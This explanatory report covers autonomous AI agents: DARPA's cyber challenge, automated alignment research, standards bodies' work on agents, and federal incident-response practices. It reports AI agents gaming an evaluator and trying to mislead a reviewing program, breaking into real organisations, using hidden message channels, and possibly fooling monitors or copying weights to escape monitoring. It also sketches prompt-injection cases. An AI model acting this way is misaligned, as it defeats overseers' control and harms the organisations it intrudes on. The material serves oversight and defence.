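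No human team attempted the same challenges, but Zhang and colleagues compared the systems with a fuzzer, a simpler program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws under favourable laboratory conditions. Six of the seven finalists each found between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, mostly ones that required understanding a complicated file format or reasoning about a recent change to the code.

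Nobody was allowed to help the systems, so ordinary breakdowns decided much of the result. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, and two leading systems largely stopped scoring around the time of that challenge, probably because their disks filled up, which a person could have fixed in minutes. Another system ran out of memory after submitting over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

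### Faults found and faults fixed

A patch can stop a program from crashing and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the planted flaws, with a proof of each one, and then had security experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts found faults in 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches and in 26 of 57 from a simpler repair agent. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

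Some of these patches hid a symptom, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should never have been endless. One gave images the wrong colours along their edges. Another stopped a crash by deleting a line that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the automatic checks would still miss the same kinds.

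After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million in bonuses to find and fix flaws in important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026. DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with the people who maintain each program, a sensible check because teams have an incentive to overcount their own discoveries. Even when a discovery is valid, users are safer only once a maintainer has accepted a correct patch and they have installed it.

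In the final, the systems produced patches for about half of the 25 real flaws. DARPA's count on the day included six real flaws in programs written in C, none of which the systems had patched. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six at about the same time, so finding a real flaw does not always prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

### Research that people have no time for

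AI developers have more ideas for making models safer than people to test them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to work on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. They report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, inventing facts and falling for prompt injection. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up, and train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned.

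A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 16% on another would score 32% (√(0.64 × 0.16)), not the ordinary average of 40%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by training for a single test. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

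For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model it trained scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

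For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each. They proposed 30 methods, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might have done better. A fairer test would give people the same computers and let them revise their work for two days.

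In 30 further runs in the study, the agents started from a human researcher's idea. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction, so human guidance at the start made no measurable difference on problems with a clear score.

People still had to guard against cheating. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those became a reported result. In most of the flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Worryingly, in eight of them, the agent, whose job was to make other models honest, tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals.

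The first version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate, because nobody yet has a good test for some of the most dangerous failures, and without a test the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Why a clear trigger matters

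An automatic emergency braking system responds to a measurable trigger with a single action. Millions of cars encounter much the same situation, and crashes are easy to count, so designers can work out how often the system is wrong and adjust it. Because it can only brake, it also cannot try to get around an obstacle by unauthorized means, as an AI agent might by looking for someone else's password.

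Other systems lack some of these advantages. A driverless car makes many more kinds of decision than an automatic brake, but all of them concern driving, and the company chooses where the car may drive. A software-repair system can test whether a program still crashes, but it can't reliably check whether its patch is right. The accounts agent has to infer people's intentions from their emails, and it may never receive feedback when it mistakenly holds an honest supplier's bill.

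The autonomous systems with the best records are usually the least like general agents. An 80% reduction in road injuries gives some support to an agent with one narrow permission, such as holding any payment that exactly matches a recent one, but it is no reason to expect an 80% reduction in mistaken payments. An operator could measure how often the agent's holds were right, as engineers did with automatic brakes, before allowing it to do more.

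People chose the problem that each of these systems worked on. DARPA's rules required the finalists to look for flaws, and Chen and colleagues specified which failures to reduce. The evidence therefore concerns systems that chose their own steps towards an assigned goal, and it is a much weaker guide to agents that act on needs nobody has stated.

### The same skill in an attacker's hands

Attackers can also use a system built to find and repair flaws. In DARPA's final, systems earned points by proving a flaw with an input that made a program fail, and an attacker could develop some of these inputs into a working attack. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so both hospitals and criminals can download them.

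Whether defenders benefit depends heavily on the share of discovered flaws they fix. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers could find 20 of them with older tools. Both sides then get a new tool that finds 80, including those 20. If defenders use it first but fix only half of what they find, attackers can find the other 40, twice as many as before. If defenders fix 90%, only eight remain. With these numbers, the tool helps defenders only if they fix more than 75%. In DARPA's final, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only 48% of the real ones.

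DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argues that attackers are already using AI, while current methods of repair are slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. If so, withholding a defensive tool would mostly hurt people who obey the law. Defenders also gain an advantage by checking new code before releasing it, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw in a program that nobody is running yet. The finalists were well suited to this work. Of the 22 planted flaws they found that the fuzzer missed, 15 were in challenges built around recent code changes.

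This reply is weaker for old software. Many machines run programs that no one maintains, and a published flaw in those programs may never get a patch. An agent that repairs software also needs permission to change it, and a prompt injection or a mistaken goal could lead the agent to misuse that permission.

### Risk-taking and false alarms

People may take more risks once they feel protected. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that drivers put too much trust in partial automation, which steers and brakes but needs a person to supervise. It also warns that supervising is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found distracted driving in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. Speeding was a factor in 24.0% of the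 crashes involving automation and 13.1% of the others.

These are shares of crashes, though, so they could differ even if nobody drove any worse. Suppose 10 of every 100 ordinary crashes involve distraction, and automation prevents 70 of the other 90 but none of those 10. Distraction then accounts for a third of the remaining crashes, although the number of distracted drivers has not changed. News coverage may add to the effect, since a driver asleep in a self-steering car is more newsworthy than one who misjudged a bend. Researchers would need to observe the same people driving with and without the automation to learn whether it makes them drive worse.

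*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the US rate of fatal crashes has not improved since 2014, despite automatic braking and other safety engineering. Drivers may have offset the benefit by taking more risks. But phones or heavier cars may also have made driving more dangerous, or automatic braking may have had little effect on the rate because it mainly prevents rear-end collisions, which kill relatively few people. The national rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cicchino's comparison of similar cars suggests that any extra risk-taking did not cancel the benefit for the crashes automatic braking is meant to prevent. Waymo passengers cannot offset the benefit by driving less carefully, because nobody in the car is driving.

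A protective system can also cause harm by acting when there is no danger. An American driver may go decades between police-reported crashes, so a car that braked needlessly once a year would do so dozens of times for every crash it could prevent. Most of these stops would be harmless, but a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. In Cicchino's study, cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often than similar cars without it, though this increase was smaller than the 50% reduction in hitting the car ahead.

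Later systems may have reduced the risk of being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than into the back of cars with human drivers. A car that detects a hazard early can slow down gradually, so better perception reduces the harm from false alarms as well as their number.

Software repair has no equivalent of a car braking gently. In the final of DARPA's competition, five of the 13 security alerts the systems judged were false, and the winning system accepted two of them as real. A hospital that let such a system repair its software unsupervised could end up with an unnecessary change, and if that change contained a mistake, the hospital might not find out until a machine stopped working.

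## Why standards bodies expect to need rules for AI agents

Few buyers could run trials like those of Waymo's taxis or DARPA's repair systems. The accounts manager has only the supplier's claims to go on, unless someone has published requirements that she can hold the supplier to. These can come from a standard, a document in which experts set out agreed terms, tests or requirements. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it.

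By late 2026 several standards bodies had begun work on AI agents and explained why they thought it necessary. Their explanations describe what committees expect to go wrong, but not how large the risk is, because they draw on expert judgement rather than counts of harm.

### How a standard is made

The main international venue for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42's programme covers terminology, data, testing, governance and ethics, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were due at SC 42's April 2026 meeting.

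A project at ISO or IEC passes through numbered stages:

1. Proposal (stage 10): a country or committee suggests a project, and members vote on whether to start it.
2. Preparation (20): the project joins the work programme, and a working group writes a draft.
3. Committee (30): members comment on the draft and try to settle their differences.
4. Enquiry (40): national bodies vote. At least two-thirds of the committee's voting members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
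5. Approval (50) and publication (60).

A second number shows progress within a stage. For example, 20.00 marks the registration of a new project, and 30.60 marks the close of the committee's comment period. A technical specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing, can skip the enquiry.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has several study groups, including Study Group 17, which handles security. The ITU can also open a focus group, a temporary forum that outsiders may join, to do preparatory work for a standard.

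### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A contract can make a standard binding on a company. If the accounts manager's company has a contract requiring its agent's supplier to meet a standard, a supplier that stops meeting it is in breach. Procurement has a similar effect on a larger scale. When a government or a big bank buys only from certified suppliers, a small software firm that wants to sell to them has to get certified.

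Some standards have legal effect. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, describes a committee that is matching ISO and IEC texts to clauses of EU regulation.

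A standard can also have influence abroad without formal recognition. China led the drafting of a standard on data quality. Fan Kefeng, a Chinese standards official, says EU bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with their rules (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*).

### Actions that reach other people's systems

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST explains in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that it did so because agents can now work for hours by themselves, write code, manage email and buy goods. Their usefulness depends on access to outside systems and internal data, and NIST expects people to hold back from using agents that they cannot rely on or connect to other software.

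NIST's initiative has three aims: to help industry write standards for agents while strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings from April about barriers to adoption in particular industries.

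The ITU puts more emphasis on danger. Its *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* lists prompt injection and identity spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone else, among the main risks. The ITU also sees a growing danger from unintended behaviour as groups of agents enter finance, health care and infrastructure management.

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report on the ITU's 2025 workshops, explains why standards bodies expect to need rules for agents. People have less contact with a more autonomous agent, so they may miss errors they would have noticed in a chatbot's answer. The ITU lists four risks that agents amplify: people delegating too broadly, security attacks, privacy loss from combining data sources, and ethical problems such as weaker accountability. It also warns of approval fatigue.

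As one of the workshop's remedies, the ITU suggests leaving judgement to an agent's model and using ordinary code for whatever must work the same way every time. In the accounts office, the model would decide whether two invoices describe the same delivery, and code would enforce the payment limit. Code would also carry passwords and permissions between systems. A model that never receives the bank password cannot reveal it in response to a forged email.

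### Who acted and on whose authority

If the manager gives the agent her own banking password and someone uses it to release £40,000 at two in the morning, the bank's records will show that she did it, even if it was the agent or a thief. Participants in the ITU's workshop wanted to replace password sharing with permissions that are limited in scope and easy to revoke.

1. The company issues the agent a digital credential that names the agent and the company it acts for. A cryptographic signature shows that the credential is genuine.
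2. The credential lists what the agent may do, such as hold any payment but release none, and when the permission ends.
3. The agent presents the credential with each request. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the company has not withdrawn the permission, and refuses anything outside the list.
4. The bank records the request under the agent's name instead of the manager's.

This becomes harder when agents delegate to one another. The accounts agent might ask a second agent to check a delivery, and the second might ask a third to search a warehouse's records. Participants called for technical ways to track and limit such chains, so that every delegated action can be traced. A natural rule would bar agents from passing on more permission than they hold.

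Existing standards leave gaps for AI agents, according to a survey of agent standards in the U.S. National Committee of the IEC's *USNC Current* (2026). Accountability is harder to assign when several agents share a decision. Agents may also need access to a system that nobody anticipated when they started work, and the survey finds a need for sound ways to authorise that access.

Reliable agent identities might have shortened the search for whoever was responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, although the agents were using stolen credentials, and a record of a stolen credential identifies its rightful owner.

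The ITU's new Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI covers behaviour as well as identity. In IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026), co-chair Amir Banifatemi distinguishes identity, which shows who is acting, from trustworthiness, which shows how that actor can be expected to behave. The group plans to produce common definitions, identity system designs, and security tests that assess agents continuously. It scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris.

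Workshop participants also warned against using one identity system everywhere. Inside a company, the employer can issue every credential. On the open web, a shop may receive a request from an unfamiliar agent and must weigh the expense of checking its identity against the risk of an impostor. A perfect record can prove that the accounts agent released the money, but a contract or court ruling must still determine whether the manager's company or the agent's supplier bears the loss.

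### Agents from different makers

Agents increasingly have to deal with agents that other companies built. If ten companies built a separate connection for each pair, they would need 45 connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With a shared protocol, each company would build only one, for a total of ten.

Several groups are already writing such protocols. The survey by the U.S. National Committee of the IEC lists two at the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source group: the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents. Ecma International has published a third, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, and the bodies that maintain the technical rules of the internet and the web have further work under way. According to the survey, early agreement or disagreement among these groups will affect whether agents can work together in the long term.

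Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, worries most about securing agents across different providers. Each provider protects its own agents in its own way, and he told the ITU, "We have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner." He wants a complete framework for trust that keeps people involved, and compares the amount of work needed to that of developing the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model four decades ago.

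The OSI model divides communication between computers into seven layers, from the electrical signal in the cable up to the program a person uses. Each layer uses the one below it regardless of how that layer is built, so one company can make the cable and another the email program. A similar model for agents might have separate layers for proving who an agent is, checking what it may do, and exchanging messages.

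Engineers still use OSI's vocabulary, but the internet was built on a rival set of protocols, TCP/IP, which already worked while committees were still completing OSI's. Similarly, formal bodies could supply the concepts for agents while faster groups supply the protocols that people use.

Shared protocols can also spread harm. The ITU lists poisoned communication between agents as a security threat. If the accounts agent accepts messages from any supplier's agent, an attacker who takes over one supplier's agent can use it to reach all of that supplier's customers.

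### What counts as an agent

Without an agreed definition of an agent, it is unclear which systems a rule covers. According to the US survey, organisations disagree about which agents need governance and which are personal productivity tools. For example, a contract that requires certification for "every AI agent" might or might not cover a small program that sorts a manager's email.

The survey bases its definition of an agent on a Chinese government document of May 2026 and a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It first defines an agent as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. It then broadens the definition to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which includes thermostats and many other devices that the first part excludes.

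The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Companies have often kept one central register of their AI systems, but according to the ITU's workshop report, they probably can't keep doing so. The report suggests that the platforms on which people build agents automatically record a few basic facts about each one, including its owner, its degree of autonomy and the data it can reach. Someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

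### Work at ISO and IEC in late 2026

SC 42 had no separate project on agents in summer 2026, according to the US survey. Its members were discussing agents and extending existing standards to cover them.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published 2023 | General; not written for agents |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | Public enquiry on the draft, autumn 2025 | Indirect |
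| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 2 | None given in the title | 20.00, October 2025 | Possible but unconfirmed |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety and AI systems | 30.60, 2026 | Covers AI systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 25880 | Organising teams of people and machines | 20.00 | Indirect |
| ISO 26983 | Governance framework for "Managing Agent Trustworthiness" | 10.20, August 2026 | Direct, if it means software agents |
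| IEC proposal 65-1151 | Agents in industrial automation | Proposal | Direct |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign roles, manage risks and keep improving its processes at each stage of AI development. If the accounts agent's supplier followed it, somebody there would be responsible for the agent and would have assessed what could go wrong. Related standards set out an eight-step method for assessing an AI system's impact and the competence auditors must have. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the supplier is managed, and a well-managed supplier can still sell an agent that holds the wrong payments. According to the US survey, it is also unsettled how the standard applies to certifying systems that include agents.

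ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI. The survey mentions amendments on generative AI and "emerging agentic concepts", without saying which amendment covers which. The first is titled "Generative AI" in the British standards institution's entry for the draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2022/Amd 1* (2025). ISO/IEC's record and the German standards institute's, DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, call the second only "Amendment 2", so neither title confirms that it covers agents. Another DIN entry shows that Europe's AI standards committee is working on Amendment 2 as well, so its definitions may also become European ones. ISO/IEC 22989-2, despite its similar number, is a separate project on health care.

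The 22440 series deals with functional safety, the part of engineering that ensures equipment protects people when something fails. Its three parts give requirements, guidance and examples. ISO's catalogue lists all three at stage 30.60, and the IEC's record shows that the comment period on the examples closed on 10 April 2026. The titles refer to AI systems, not agents. The series may matter more for an agent that runs factory machinery than for one that pays bills.

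The newest agent proposals come from other committees. In August 2026, ISO (2026) listed a proposed framework for "Managing Agent Trustworthiness", though the title does not specify AI agents. The proposal came from ISO's committee on distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. Members were voting on whether to start it, with a target date of 30 October. IEC's *Agents in industrial automation* describes a proposed series for factories that would explain what agents are and help companies decide whether to use several together.

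The ITU is further ahead on AI agent interoperability, for which it approved a framework and requirements (F.748.93) on 29 August. It has also tried to coordinate with other bodies. In July its Study Group 17 sent a statement about its programme on agents to SC 42 and to ISO and IEC's joint security committee, and invited them to the focus group. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed the major outcomes of the May 2026 meeting of SC 42's parent committee. They included a new advisory group on the metaverse but nothing on agents, although the committee did start a survey about future work.

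### How the bodies weigh benefits and risks

All these bodies expect agents to be useful, mostly by raising productivity. NIST speaks of a "productivity promise" and wants Americans and the rest of the world to share the benefits. The US survey also lists better decisions, efficiency and innovation. The IEC's factory proposal is meant to help industry adopt the technology, and its statement of purpose does not give safety as a reason.

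The ITU's workshop report comes closest to presenting autonomy as a protection against risk. It describes giving up some control to agents, and accepting some inconsistency, in exchange for "robustness, efficiency, and quality". A more robust system might fail less often, but the report gives far more space to the ways agents can go wrong. Study Group 17 is developing models for proactive cyber defence, which could include agents that stop attacks, though the ITU does not say that they do.

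These standards bodies therefore describe the risks of agents in terms of safety and the benefits in terms of output. In making the case for standards, none of them compares the harm agents might cause with the harm people already cause without them. NIST treats slow adoption as the harm from too little trust, and does not count the accidents that agents would have prevented had they been in use.

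A standards committee that considers only wrongful holds might require the accounts agent to ask before placing any hold, even at night, when the answer would come too late. If the committee also considered missed duplicates, it would be more likely to let the agent place a reversible hold without asking.

### Slow committees and fast-changing agents

Critics object that formal standards take too long. The ITU's governance report says that they usually take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, and that such procedures cannot keep pace with agents. The new ISO projects listed in August have timetables of 18, 24 or 36 months. A project that began in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, would be due in July 2029 on the longest timetable.

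ISO/IEC registered the second part of the functional-safety series in May 2024, and nearly two years later the series had only reached the end of a comment period. Committees also have to agree on which of them covers what. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) objected that another committee's proposal on testing machine learning overlapped heavily with a document already in progress.

Supporters can reply that the ITU uses focus groups to speed up new standards, as InfoCom's *Νέα ομάδα της ITU θα εξετάσει την εμπιστοσύνη στους AI* (2026) notes. This is only a partial answer, because the group on agents scheduled its first meeting for four months after its launch and reports to Study Group 17 instead of issuing standards itself.

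Some requirements for agents change slowly. However capable the next model is, a bank will want to know who sent an instruction, what permission they had and how to withdraw that permission. But a test of whether agents can find a password in an old email may be out of date before a standards committee votes on it. Committees could reasonably concentrate on identity, permissions and records, and leave tests of behaviour to organisations that can revise them every few months.

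How quickly a standard is produced also affects whether anyone uses it. The governance report finds that adopting formal AI standards is still uncommon, because companies can use faster, unofficial frameworks instead. There are several of these, so a supplier can pick the least demanding one.

### Who writes the rules

Large companies can afford to send experts to committees, while small firms, charities and many poorer countries often cannot. The governance report says staff of the largest technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week attending, which must be a team's combined total, and concludes that these companies have disproportionate influence. Three HP employees wrote the US survey, which calls for standards that are voluntary and "industry-led". NIST also wants industry to lead.

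Governments also compete for influence. In its announcement, NIST writes of "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. 付 reports that China now leads work on 29 basic international AI standards, and that the government organised leading companies and research institutes to do this work. 付 also reports that officials describe a shift from participating to leading.

The argument for including companies is that they know how their agents work, and a committee without them might write requirements nobody could meet. Voting rules also limit companies' power at ISO and IEC, because national bodies cast the votes, one each. The ITU's focus group is open to any interested expert.

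Voting is a weaker check than it appears, because whoever writes the draft decides what the others vote on. A company whose agent records only its final actions would prefer a standard that requires nothing more. The honest supplier whose payment the accounts agent wrongly holds would benefit from fuller records, but has probably never heard of the committee. Paying the expenses of consumer groups and small firms would help more than just allowing them to take part.

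### Designs fixed too early

According to the US survey, moving too slowly on standards risks fragmentation and lost trust, but moving too quickly risks locking in immature approaches. For example, a rule in early 2025 requiring a person to approve every action would have seemed cautious, but suppliers would have built their products around it before tests showed how little such approval achieves.

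A committee can reduce this danger by specifying a result rather than a method. It might require that an agent's safeguards stop nine in ten planted fraudulent payments and let the supplier choose between human approval, an automated check and a limit in the bank's own software. Such requirements are harder to write, because someone has to design the test and keep suppliers from tuning their agents to it. As another precaution, the workshop report suggests starting with the governance of single agents before attempting rules for groups.

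Waiting can also limit later choices. If most companies adopt a protocol with weak identity checks while committees deliberate, replacing it later may be as hard as revising a bad standard.

Some choices are difficult whenever they are made, because they depend on values. The governance report notes that formal procedures don't work well for matters such as fairness across different legal systems. For the accounts agent, somebody has to decide how much weight to give a week's delay to an honest supplier compared with a loss to the company, and that weight affects when the agent should act. Engineers have no special authority to choose it. A standard could instead leave this choice to the operator and require her to record how many holds were wrong and how many duplicates got through, so that suppliers and courts could judge her decision.

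## What the first rules for AI agents require

The rules that governments had published by December 2026 mostly leave that choice to the operator. They focus on what an agent can reach, who can stop it and what records remain. The most detailed are ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October, after a summer in which agents from several developers broke into real organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. An accounts office can still use many of these precautions.

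The practices follow an incident through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

### Preparing for an agent to overstep

Preparation begins with technical controls (practice 1). The agencies reason that an operator can't list in advance everything an agent might try, because agents can act by themselves and do not behave the same way every time. She should give an agent only the access its task needs, state clearly what is in scope, and block every network address except those on an approved list. She should also use single-use infrastructure (computers that she wipes or discards after each run) and close any channel between agents that the task doesn't require, such as the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July.

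NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in these controls. Developers should give particular attention to ways of copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a copy could run where nobody monitors it.

Before operators rely on their controls, they should also have both people and AI systems try to get past them. The agencies would use AI for this testing only where an out-of-scope action could not harm a critical system. An agent that searches for gaps in the controls may exploit one, as AISI found when its test agents attacked real people and projects.

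Staff also need to know what to do when a control fails (practice 2). In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about agents using the store as a message board and let the run continue. The agencies recommend agreed criteria for how serious an incident is, regular drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run starts or resumes, so that whoever is on call does not have to make that decision.

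Developers already use some outside evaluators. Critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Those firms would know more about intrusions, but perhaps less about why a model behaves as it does.

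### Detecting and stopping an incident

Operators have to define each agent's boundary before they can monitor for unexpected activity (practice 3), because they need something to compare the agent's actions with. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists four layers to watch: the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on, and the network. Network records may show a strange connection even when the agent's written reasoning looks harmless.

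The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. The accounts manager could leave a fake bank password in an old email and ask the bank to tell her if anyone tries it. No legitimate task requires that password, so the canary would raise very few false alarms, unlike a detector that judges whether a bill looks suspicious. But the canary would miss an agent that oversteps without trying the password.

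Monitors also need to be tested and protected (practice 4). Many are AI models that read what the agent writes, so an agent could write text that misleads its monitor, much as a fraudster's email misleads the agent. Operators should treat everything the agent produces as a possible attack on the monitor, and should deny the agent access to the logs.

The agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, but companies have few practical alternatives. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for monitoring because of the volume of data. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged before and during the Hugging Face attack would need about 15 working weeks. People can realistically check only a sample and the most serious alerts, so human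 oversight depends heavily on how well the AI monitors select what to pass on.

Once an incident begins, operators should collect and keep evidence (practice 5). AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce what happened. The agencies want operators to save the model, its environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected. They also ask for records of rejected tool calls, which show what an agent attempted even when a control stopped it. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family, partly because a model may interpret a closely related model's reasoning too charitably, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

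Stopping the activity (practice 6) should be partly automatic. Operators should shut down the affected runs, revoke any credentials the agent obtained, and pause similar agents, which may have the same fault. They also need to remove hidden channels and altered code that would let the activity resume. Participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For example, disconnecting the accounts agent's computer would not cancel a payment instruction already waiting at the bank.

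### Restarting and reporting

Before restarting, operators should verify and strengthen containment (practice 7). They rebuild from a known clean version, fix the weaknesses the agent used, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps. A replay is a useful minimum test, but it covers only one of the routes an agent may take.

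Incidents during training need more care because if developers penalise only the behaviour their monitors noticed, the model may learn to avoid detection. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The last three practices cover reporting, which the agencies expect throughout an incident. Operators should notify affected parties (practice 8), including those whose systems an agent passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Those parties may not know that anything has happened, and they may need to change passwords or look for stolen data. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June, the Australian government did not hear from the company for 12 weeks.

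Operators should meet any legal duty to report to government, and then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA details of control incidents and near-misses (practice 9). Reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computers, because other developers could not learn from the damage alone what to look for in their own agents. Operators should also share information with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate (practice 10), so that others can learn from incidents that did not affect them.

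### When the instruction comes from an attacker

The agencies exclude prompt injection and backdoors deliberately built into a model from their definition of a control incident. In both cases, an outsider chose the action and used the agent to carry it out. The National Law Review describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

Ordinary security rules cover what this leaves out. Under US law, a cybersecurity incident includes any event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, whether or not an AI agent took part. If a forged email leads the accounts agent to change a supplier's bank details, the company would treat this like any other intrusion or fraud. It would revoke the agent's access, call the bank, keep the email as evidence and make whatever reports the law requires. To prevent a repeat, it could use a familiar safeguard,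 such as requiring a person to confirm new bank details by telephone.

One event can include both instructed and uninstructed actions. Suppose the agent makes the single payment requested in the forged email, then deletes the entry from its log without being asked. An investigator who stopped at the email would miss the deletion, from which she could learn something about the agent.

Messages from other agents are harder to classify. On the board that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents recruited one another, and some joined because their peers were already taking part. If a peer's message counted as an attacker's instruction, many of these agents would have been following instructions, and the best-known control incident of 2026 would only partly count as one. The agencies surely do not intend this, since their definition covers incidents involving several agents, but its wording does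 not settle the question.

### Ten tenets for agent identity

Both kinds of incident are easier to contain if the operator knows which agent acted and what it had permission to do. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for this in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They apply to both companies and consumers.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give every agent its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it serves but traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent should decide only what to try, and a separate system should decide what it is allowed to do. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to change the record of its actions.

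In some cases, an agent's identity still has to be connected to a person's. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own name, with permissions for that job. If it is doing a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Suppose the accounts agent may hold payments of any size, but a clerk may hold only those under £5,000. When acting for the clerk, the agent could hold a £3,000 payment but not a £40,000 one, and the log would show both names.

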